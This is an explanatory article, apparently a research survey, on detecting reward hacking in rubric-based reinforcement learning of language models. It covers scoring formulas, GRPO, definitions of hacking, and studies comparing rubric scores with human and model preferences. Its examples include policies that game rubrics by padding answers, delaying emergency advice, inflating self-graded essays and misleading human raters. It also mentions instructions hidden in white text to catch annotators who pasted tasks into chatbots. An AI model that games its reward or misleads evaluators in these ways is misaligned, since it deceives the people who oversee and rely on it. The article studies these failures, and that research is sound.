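# How to tell whether a language model is gaming its rubric: preference gaps, checks of stated reasoning, and consistency across criteria and rubrics

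## What is a rubric reward, and what counts as hacking it?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, the answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. Medical advice and literary writing can't be checked this way, so a common substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt, each with a weight. A second language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

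Such a reward measures quality only indirectly, and a model can learn to collect points without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The policy is the model in training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one training step, and the base model is the policy before this training began. The training judge is the grading model (called a "verifier" or "proxy judge" in some papers), and the training score is its weighted total.

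### From an answer to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. One medical prompt describes a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is also dangerous.

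The rubric for this prompt has seven criteria, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a terse answer calculates the 780, recommends 150 over four hours and stops. A dose-free answer also calculates the 780, explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first and warns about overcorrection, but omits the amount to give.

| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer | Dose-free answer |
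|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | met | not in doubt: met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | not met | met |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | met | not met |

The last criterion describes a fault, hence the negative weight. The judge still reports only whether the description fits the answer, so "met" is bad news in that row. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ for the verdict, 1 for met and 0 for not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the score as

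$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of a wanted criterion by meeting it and the weight of a fault by avoiding it. Here the weights, ignoring signs, add up to 15. The terse answer skips the explanation and commits the fault, so it earns only 5 + 5, which gives 10/15, or 0.67. The dose-free answer earns 5 + 4, plus 1 for avoiding the fault, which is also 10/15. They tie, although the prompt asked for a dose and only the terse answer gives one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property of weighted sums "compensation" and traces much of the hacking in medical training to it.

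The formula varies between papers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each fault subtracts its weight, the divisor includes only the positive weights, and the result is clipped to between 0 and 1, so both answers get 9/14. Gunjal and colleagues reword faults as virtues before training, so every criterion adds points. For any one prompt, these versions are linear rescalings of each other unless a score is clipped, so they rank the answers the same way. Gunjal and colleagues also test a bigger change, implicit aggregation, where the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This did best in their experiments, but a single rating doesn't show which criterion earned which points, and several ways of detecting hacking need that information.

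### How the score changes the policy

Most of this work trains with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and the judge scores all of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

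The result is the answer's advantage. GRPO makes every token (word or word fragment) of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely, in small, limited steps. Suppose that, in a group of four answers to the bicarbonate prompt, a complete answer scores 15/15, the terse and dose-free answers score 10/15 each, and an answer containing only the calculation scores 5/15. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the policy moves towards the complete answer and away from the bare calculation.

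Because only comparisons within the group matter, a judge's bonus has no effect on training if it is the same for every answer. If all the answers tie, the model learns nothing from them, which is why *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires the reward to be designed to produce a spread of scores.

The division also gives larger advantages to a group with little variation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Suppose three answers now score 15/15, and the fourth scores 14/15 because it leaves out the risk warning. The fourth answer's advantage is −1.73, which is more negative than the one the bare calculation received for missing ten points. So once the answers to a prompt have become alike, GRPO can strongly reinforce any small difference in the judge's scores, whether or not the difference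 is real.

### What counts as hacking

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The modern wording dates from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, but many of the key ideas appear in Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, in place of human judgement. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the imitation's score kept rising, while the original's score rose at first and then fell.

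For reinforcement learning they fitted the original's score with the curve

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Larger imitations had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more training before the turn.

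Rubric rewards can follow the same course. Hacking, then, means that the training score goes up while the quality it stands for stays flat or goes down. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this into symbols by splitting the score into three parts. With $q$ for true quality, $B$ for the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ for random noise,

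$$R = q + B + \varepsilon$$

Hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $q$ stagnates or falls. This definition is less exact than it looks, because the equation is true by construction (any score can be divided into true quality and a remainder) and assumes that quality is a single number on the same scale as the score. The definition does help with cases where $q$ and $B$ both rise, which are easy to mislabel. The score then exaggerates the gain, but the policy is still getting better, so this does not yet count as hacking.

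There are other definitions of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal one. It calls a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, unhackable if raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Almost no proxy meets this condition. If the policy may be any random mixture of behaviours, a proxy meets it only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Practically every useful rubric is therefore hackable in principle, and the remaining question is whether a particular training run hacks it.

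Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy. Hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, and the second excludes results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy's.

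These choices affect which runs count as hacking. Suppose quality starts at 50, climbs to 60 and slips back to 55 while the score keeps rising. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because 55 is still above 50, but Wang and colleagues would call it hacking from the peak onwards. If quality had stayed at 60, Wang and colleagues would still call it hacking, whereas *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the related term "overoptimisation" only when quality strictly falls. Wang and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for deciding when to stop training, because training past the peak doesn't improve quality. A fall below the base model is more serious and deserves separate mention.

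### Judge error and rubric omission

The score can diverge from quality in two ways, and a check that detects one can miss the other. In a judge error, the training judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. In a rubric omission, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the criteria leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues call these verifier failure and rubric-design limitations.

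Suppose the training judge wrongly marks the dose criterion as met because it infers a sensible dose from the dose-free answer's passage about correcting only part of the deficit. The answer now scores 15/15, including five points it has not earned. It also outranks the terse answer, so GRPO reinforces an answer that never gives the doctor a dose. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training judges repeatedly gave credit for inferred content, for half of a two-part criterion, and for merely being on the right topic. These errors occurred even though the grading instructions told the judge to answer "not met" if any part of a criterion was missing.

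As an example of a rubric omission, suppose an answer meets all four criteria but also includes three pages on the chemistry of acidosis, citing a clinical trial that never took place. It correctly scores 15/15 because the rubric has no criterion about padding or invented evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar real case, in which a rubric-trained policy's answer to an emergency first advises calling 911 after 2,165 characters, and no criterion prohibited putting that advice so late.

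A stronger judge applying the same four criteria would take back the five unearned points from the dose-free answer and leave the padded answer at full marks. A doctor who has never seen the rubric, and who just picks the better of two answers, might well reject both, but that choice alone would not reveal which kind of fault was to blame. If $R^*$ is the score that an error-free judge would give under the same rubric, the whole discrepancy splits neatly:

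$$R - q = (R - R^*) + (R^* - q)$$

The first bracket is judge error. The second is rubric omission in a broad sense, because it also includes badly chosen weights and the way a weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. Researchers disagree about how much of the second bracket comes from missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what rubrics leave unspecified. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered a third of the quality lost in training by requiring the same criteria to be met together in groups, without changing their wording.

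Omissions are hard to avoid in a rubric, because its writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could go wrong. Fault criteria make up only 13.1 per cent of the criteria in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, using a different set of model-written rubrics. The model scored 37.2 per cent overall on held-back HealthBench prompts whether or not the training rubrics included fault criteria. They suggest that this is because a useful fault criterion has to anticipate how the model will fail, and the models writing the rubrics do this poorly. It is also possible that fault criteria helped in ways that a rubric-based benchmark doesn't measure.

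### Bias, noise, overfitting and trade-offs

A judge can be wrong without the policy exploiting its error. If it overrates every answer by ten points, its whole score curve shifts up by that amount. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Dropout* that a constant shift cannot make one judge's curve fall while another's rises. A judge that overrates only long answers is more dangerous. The base model may write few of them, so the bias has little effect at first, but hacking begins when training leads the policy to write longer answers. Yang and colleagues therefore use divergence between two judges' curves as their signal of hacking and ignore the size of the gap. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors may also change as the policy's style changes, which could make the curves diverge without any hacking.

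Random noise does not produce a fall either, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the score is quality plus independent noise, both following a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$E[q \mid R=s] = E[q] + (s - E[R])\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of each extra point of score reflects better quality. Quality still rises with the score, so a fall in quality needs another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause in their experiments was drift, in which the policy moved towards kinds of answer that the reward model had not been trained on and scored less reliably.

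Overfitting is more closely related to hacking, and sources use the two terms inconsistently. An overfitted policy does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas a policy that hacks can keep scoring well on new prompts, with the same judge and style of rubric, without giving better answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* therefore classes over-optimisation as a problem of measurement, not generalisation. But *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics, and Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The distinction matters in practice because adding prompts helps against ordinary overfitting but does little against hacking if the same exploitable judge scores every new prompt.

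Trade-offs are the hardest to tell apart from hacking, because a policy may improve one aspect of quality by giving up some of another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a usable test by tracking two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training. Ordinary rubric training of a small model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

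At least 10.8 points of the lost appropriateness were unnecessary for the gain in coverage. Training on regrouped criteria, with added clauses that void a group when the answer commits a serious fault, scored higher on both measures, with 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness. It is less clear whether the remaining gap to the base model's 54.1 on appropriateness was avoidable. The paper attributes it to a real trade-off, since the base model scored high by giving conservative answers that failed most of the coverage criteria. That may be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone, because it depends on how much appropriateness a patient or doctor would give up for the extra coverage.

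### Quality without a direct measurement

These distinctions all refer to true quality, which nobody observes. Gao and colleagues defined their "true" reward as the output of a six-billion-parameter model, and they warn that the labels used to train such a model may not reflect what people want. Wang and colleagues add a known bias to a judge's score and treat the original score as unbiased, so their standard is also a language model's grade.

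An ordinary training run does not offer even that much, so researchers can only compare the training score with a second measure. This could be a rubric-free preference (a choice between two answers by someone who has not seen the rubric), the grades of a stronger model (a reference judge), or the score on held-out criteria that never entered the reward. Each of these measures has its own errors. When one diverges from the training score, at least one of the two has stopped tracking quality, but the gap alone does not show which.

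## Do people prefer the answers that score higher?

The most direct check on the training score is to compare two answers side by side and ask which is better. The score itself can't show this, because training is designed to raise it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) likens the rubric to a referee whose score is bound to rise, whether the policy has improved or has only learned the referee's quirks.

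### Running the test

The experimenter holds some prompts back from training and collects two answers to each, one from the base model and one from a checkpoint, then removes anything that reveals which model wrote which answer. Raters see the prompt and both answers, but not the rubric, and either pick the better answer or call a tie. The checkpoint's win rate is the share of prompts on which raters pick its answer.

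A win rate and a change in rubric score are in different units, so it helps to convert the rubric score to a win rate by counting the prompts on which the checkpoint's answer scores higher. Suppose its answer scores higher on 80 of 100 prompts, but raters prefer it on only 30. Even if all 30 are among the 80, the score and the raters disagree on the other 50. If raters had preferred it on 75, there would be little sign of hacking, although the score could still exaggerate the size of the improvement.

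Some raters favour an answer because of its position. With human raters, randomising the order is usually enough, because the bias then affects both models equally. Model raters can judge every pair twice, once in each order. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a win only if the trained policy's answer wins in both orders, or wins in one and ties in the other. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie. In *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two language models compared pairs of video scripts in both orders, and over 80 per cent of the preferences stayed the same.

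Length is harder to deal with, because rubric training tends to make answers longer. In the medical experiment described below, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Raters may mistake length for thoroughness, or may dislike it whatever the content. One remedy is to limit length during training. When Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, they penalised any plan of more than 750 words. Another remedy is to look separately at pairs whose answers are about equally long. But if the policy has learned to pad its answers, this comparison leaves out the harm done by the padding. It is safer to report the win rate both for all pairs and for pairs of similar length.

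Length can also undo the blinding. A rater who sees a hundred pairs in which one answer is always nearly three times as long will soon recognise the style, even without labels. Knowledge of the rubric is easier to control. Goel and colleagues had their raters record preferences before reading the criteria and told them not to revise those preferences afterwards. After catching one annotator using a language model in a pilot, they also hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to detect anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

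### How many pairs are enough?

If raters prefer the checkpoint on a share $p$ of $n$ independently chosen prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 pairs and a win rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/300} = 0.029$, and the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points either way. A win rate of 54 per cent is therefore compatible with no preference, but 57 per cent is not. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

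The test is therefore better at detecting a fall in quality than at detecting stagnation, even though a rising score with stagnant quality also counts as hacking. A result of 50 per cent from 300 pairs is consistent with no improvement, but also with a true win rate of 55 per cent. Finding the point in training where quality began to fall is harder still. If an experimenter compares two checkpoints with the base model, using 300 separate prompts for each, the margin of error on the difference between their win rates is about 8 points, so a drop from 60 to 55 per cent would be too small to detect reliably.

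Adding raters per pair usually helps less than adding prompts. Three people who read the same pair react partly to the same features, so 100 pairs judged by three people each can provide less information than 300 pairs judged by one person each. The formula also ignores variation between training runs. A second run with the same settings but a different random seed may produce a different policy, and adding raters for one checkpoint can't reveal that. A win rate also counts narrow and overwhelming preferences equally, which is a good reason to collect ratings as well.

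### People and a model grade the same essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with human raters in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One language model played two roles under separate instructions. As judge, it graded an essay and suggested improvements, and as author, it rewrote the essay. The judge then graded the new version, and the cycle continued for five rounds. The model's weights never changed, so the pressure to raise the score acted only through the text in its context.

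The experiment started with 23 college application essays by human writers. The model marked each essay from 1 to 10 on four rubric items: Conventions (grammar and punctuation), Depth, Details and Style. It also gave an overall mark. Pan and colleagues then recruited 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, and three of them marked each essay on the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of edits, so none could compare drafts to tell which came later.

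GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks, but as the rounds went on, GPT-3.5 marked its own edits much higher than the annotators did. Its marks rose and then levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both sets of marks kept rising. On the other three, the human marks stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. This may be because correct punctuation leaves less room for disagreement than vividness or voice, and GPT-3.5 kept correcting the punctuation.

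To test whether GPT-3.5 was just a poor judge of essays, Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge mark them one at a time, using the same rubric but with no record of the earlier rounds. Its marks stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's marks drifted away from the human annotators'. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The inflation therefore seems to have come from the shared history, which Pan and colleagues suspect led both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 also marked its edits above the human level, but there the human marks rose in the later rounds instead of falling.

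The annotators marked each essay separately with the rubric in front of them, so this did not test which essays people prefer without a rubric. People and the model used the same four items, so the gap between their marks reflects how each applied the rubric and is evidence of judge error. If the rubric left out something important about essay quality, it could have misled both.

### The same judges, with and without the rubric

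To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared raters' preferences with and without the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a strong training judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the final checkpoint with the base model. These raters preferred the checkpoint on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

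The same three models reversed their verdict on the same answers when they judged without the rubric. Leaving out ties, both kinds of judging gave a majority verdict on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority favoured the checkpoint with the rubric and the base model without it; the reverse happened on only 8. These counts don't exactly reproduce the headline percentages, presumably because the two calculations treat ties differently. The sampling error on 500 prompts is below 4 points at this win rate, so an unlucky choice of prompts can't explain the result. Without the rubric, each of the three judges preferred the base model on 68 to 73 per cent of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on any one judge.

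The rubric-free judges also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Base model | Checkpoint | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
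| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the original prompts, the checkpoint improved only in completeness, which a list of wanted facts rewards most directly. The HealthBench repeat showed a much weaker effect in the same direction, with the rubric-free judges preferring the base model on about 57 per cent of the prompts without ties and the overall rating barely changing.

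Mahmoud and colleagues made three other runs, replacing the medical prompts with science prompts, the strong training judge with a weaker one (GPT-4o-mini), or both. The base model did better than the trained checkpoint in all of them. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. (This comparison appears to use only GPT-5.4's ratings, which would explain the small difference from the table.) In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. The checkpoint came closest to matching the base model in the strong-judge science run, where it won 37.6 per cent of the rubric-free comparisons. Ratings still fell with the stronger judge, though by less, which suggests that the rubrics were partly at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it contains and seldom for avoiding errors.

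The judging was "rubric-free" only in the sense that the judges did not see the training rubric. Their instructions amounted to another rubric. They had to score conciseness, and they were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but rubric-trained policies tend to fail by writing such lists, so the instructions probably widened the gap.

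The scale for factual correctness may have widened it too, because it counts errors rather than measuring their rate. One or two incorrect claims earn a 5, and five or more earn a 1. An answer that makes three times as many claims at the same error rate will therefore get a lower mark. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, for a given prompt, answers that met more of the rubric tended to contain more incorrect claims but not a higher proportion of them. More false statements in a medical answer are still bad for the patient, but the fall of 0.85 does not prove that the policy's claims became more likely to be false.

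### Can models stand in for people?

All the raters in that experiment were language models. The reversal shows that they judged the answers differently with and without the rubric, but not that doctors or patients would prefer the base model's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts, with reasonable results, but only on whether an answer meets a single criterion. A judge can do that well and still disagree with experts about which of two answers is better.

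Other model raters have given similar verdicts in medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. These figures average over three training seeds, so they depend less on the choice of seed than the four runs above, which used one seed each. Outside medicine, the judges' verdicts were more mixed, and both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing.

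Model raters do prefer some rubric-trained policies. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports small gains from two rubric-free judges from different model families. The policy only rewrote search queries, and a separate model, unchanged by training, wrote the answers from the search results. This may have been an unusually safe setting for a rubric because the policy had no direct way to pad an answer.

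Goel and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how well model raters predict human preferences. They asked three models to choose between the research plans that their human experts had compared. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority choice on 75.3 per cent of plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 on 50.0 per cent. The models' majority vote matched it on 69.2 per cent. However, the experts mostly chose the trained model's plan, so a rater could have matched them often by always choosing that plan. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.30 for the models' majority vote.

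Errors on single pairs may cancel out when comparing policies overall, but they don't always. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), model judges scored one policy highest of all the trained policies, while human annotators, who disliked its verbosity, consistently ranked it low. Its reward came from a reward model, not from a list of criteria. Those judges were too generous to long answers. If the judges in the medical experiment had the same weakness, people would have been even harsher on the checkpoint than those judges were. But the medical judges had instructions to penalise padding, which may have cancelled the bias or overcorrected it.

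### Cases where people preferred the trained policy

Human comparisons of rubric-trained policies are still few and small, and their results are more favourable. Weng and colleagues took 150 prompts from three benchmarks of writing and other open-ended tasks, and asked three non-expert annotators to compare a 7-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training. By majority vote, the trained model won 76 comparisons, tied 61 and lost 13.

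The win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. The same votes give 51 per cent if wins are divided by all pairs, 71 per cent if a tie counts as half a win, and 85 per cent if ties are left out, so comparing win rates between papers requires knowing which method each one used. Wins far outnumber losses under all three methods. Four model raters that judged the same pairs also favoured the higher-scoring answers, with 95 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses by majority vote. They gave fewer ties than the people did.

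This is good evidence that training helped, but weaker evidence about rubrics, because Weng and colleagues combined the rubric score with a model's rating of overall quality and, where the prompt allowed it, automatic checks of requirements such as word counts. The overall rating could penalise a fault that the rubric had left out. A policy trained on the rubric alone would lack that protection.

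Tian and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers from a model trained with an evolving rubric to answers from one trained with fixed rubrics. Their method replaces a criterion during training once every answer in a group earns full marks on it, and the most successful version bases the replacement on a flaw in the current answers. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of video scripts, one from this version and one from the model trained with fixed rubrics, with three ratings per pair. The evolving rubric won 38 comparisons and lost 13, with 9 tied or unresolved. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives 70.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 60.0 to 80.8. People therefore noticed something that the model had not learned from fixed rubrics, but we can't tell whether training with fixed rubrics had made the writing worse, because the students never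 saw the base model's scripts.

Goel and colleagues ran the most thorough human study. A language model wrote research goals based on published machine-learning papers, with ten criteria for each goal. Another model was trained to write plans for such goals, and a frozen copy of the starting model judged its plans during training. After training, 25 experts compared the trained model's plans with the starting model's for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 per cent of judgements, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. On a ten-point scale of usefulness, the starting model's plans averaged 7.31 and the trained model's averaged 7.89.

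The margin is about what the formula above gives for 300 independent judgements. Because three experts judged each pair, treating their judgements as independent would usually make the margin too small, but here it may be fair. If each expert independently had a 70 per cent chance of preferring the trained model's plan, all three would agree on about 37 goals, splitting roughly 34 to 3. The actual split among unanimous goals was 31 to 2, so the experts agreed with one another about as often as they would if their judgements were independent. The study therefore supports the trained model as a whole but provides little evidence about any single plan. The model raters' low agreement is also less of a concern, because the experts had little settled opinion on individual plans for them to match.

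In this case the rubric score and the preferences moved together. After recording their preferences, the experts judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8 per cent of the criteria, up from 73.8. Three frontier models graded the full test set far more strictly, but their average rose by a similar amount, from 25.6 to 31.4 per cent.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 77.1 per cent of judgements on meeting the stated requirements and 72.5 per cent on soundness, but in only 43.7 per cent on clarity and 36.4 per cent on feasibility. Given the sampling error, the shortfall in clarity is borderline, but the shortfall in feasibility is clear. During training, the judge whose score the model was trained to raise gave the plans steadily higher marks for saving money and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader used only for evaluation, gave the same plans declining marks.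 The experts' preferences on feasibility agree with Claude Sonnet 4's marks and not with the training judge's.

These results don't contradict the medical reversal, because Goel and colleagues took several precautions against hacking. Besides capping the length, they made the training judge list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, and withheld credit for a criterion if the relevant part of the plan was vague, poorly justified or needlessly costly. They also chose when to stop, and the experts compared only plans from step 100 of training. From around step 120, the training score kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's score began to diverge from it, and the plans were filling up with superfluous detail.

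## When scores and human preference disagree, which should be believed?

Human preferences can also be wrong, because raters are hasty or biased or because a fault is hard to see. To compare raters' errors with a rubric's, researchers need answers whose relative quality they already know. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make such answers for 30 legal tasks, then had practising lawyers judge them with and without a rubric.

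### Lawyers judge with and without a rubric

The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. For a given task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

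In pairwise choices, the lawyers picked the answer from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time. Rubric scores put the higher level ahead only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Yang, Chen and colleagues also pooled all the judgements on each task and correlated the resulting order with the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores (1 means the order matches the intended one, and 0 means the two are unrelated). Pairwise choices were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

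The correlations make the difference look much larger than the win rates do, mostly because of pooling. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 pairwise choices. If each choice is independently right with probability 0.669, the majority of 17 is right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent if the probability is 0.542. The pooled results were close to these figures. Pairwise choices put 91 per cent of the pairs of levels in the intended order, and average rubric scores put 57 per cent in that order. A correlation over only three levels also drops sharply with each mistake, from 1 to 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places.

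Win rates are therefore the better guide for judging a single pair of answers. The advantage of pairwise choice was 12.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.7 to 18.6. The difference is real, but lawyers who are right two times in three are still often wrong. Pooling judgments helps only when the errors cancel out. If a rubric gives more points to the worse answer on average, adding graders makes that average more precise but doesn't correct it.

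The rubrics did badly partly because they seldom distinguished the answers. The two answers received the same number of points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion that awards points. The excellent answer got more points than the good one in 13.3 per cent of all comparisons and fewer in 11.1 per cent. In a sample of five rubrics, 80 per cent of the items concerned the six qualities, but most of those items were about completeness. This looks like rubric omission, though the experiment used only one rubric per task, and a better set of rubrics might have closed some of the gap.

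### How much of the lawyers' advantage was length?

The bigger problem is that the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the pairs. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the higher-quality one more often than any lawyer in the study did.

Yang, Chen and colleagues followed this up by bringing back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had made before. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. A simple way to read this is to suppose that length adds $L$ to the win rate when the excellent answer is longer and takes away $L$ when it is shorter, while everything else adds $Q$ both times:

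$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage over chance. At equal length the excellent answer would win about 57 per cent of the time, not far above the 54.2 per cent for rubric scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different pairs and the rubric scores aren't corrected for length. The estimate is also rough, since the share of the advantage left after removing length could be anywhere from 6 to 57 per cent. A longer legal memo may also contain more useful analysis, in which case some of $L$ is quality.

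The intended order also records how good each answer was meant to be, not how good it turned out. GPT-5.4 preferred the answer meant to be excellent to the one meant to be good in only 69 of 100 test pairs, so some of the lawyers' "errors" may have been correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues chose these subtle differences to keep the task from being trivial. The prompts also moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas a policy that hacks its rubric tends to gain on one quality and lose on others. The experiment therefore can't show how well lawyers or rubrics judge such answers.

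The lawyers seemed to prefer longer answers. If other raters share that preference, it should favor a rubric-trained policy that writes longer answers, so it cannot explain why those raters reject the policy's answers.

### People who approve wrong answers

The evidence against trusting human raters is strongest where faults are hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is modeled on human approval instead of a rubric. They gave small models two tasks with known right answers. One was to answer a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs, and hidden tests checked whether they worked.

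For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained separate policies on two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 readers and 10 programming students judged answers produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

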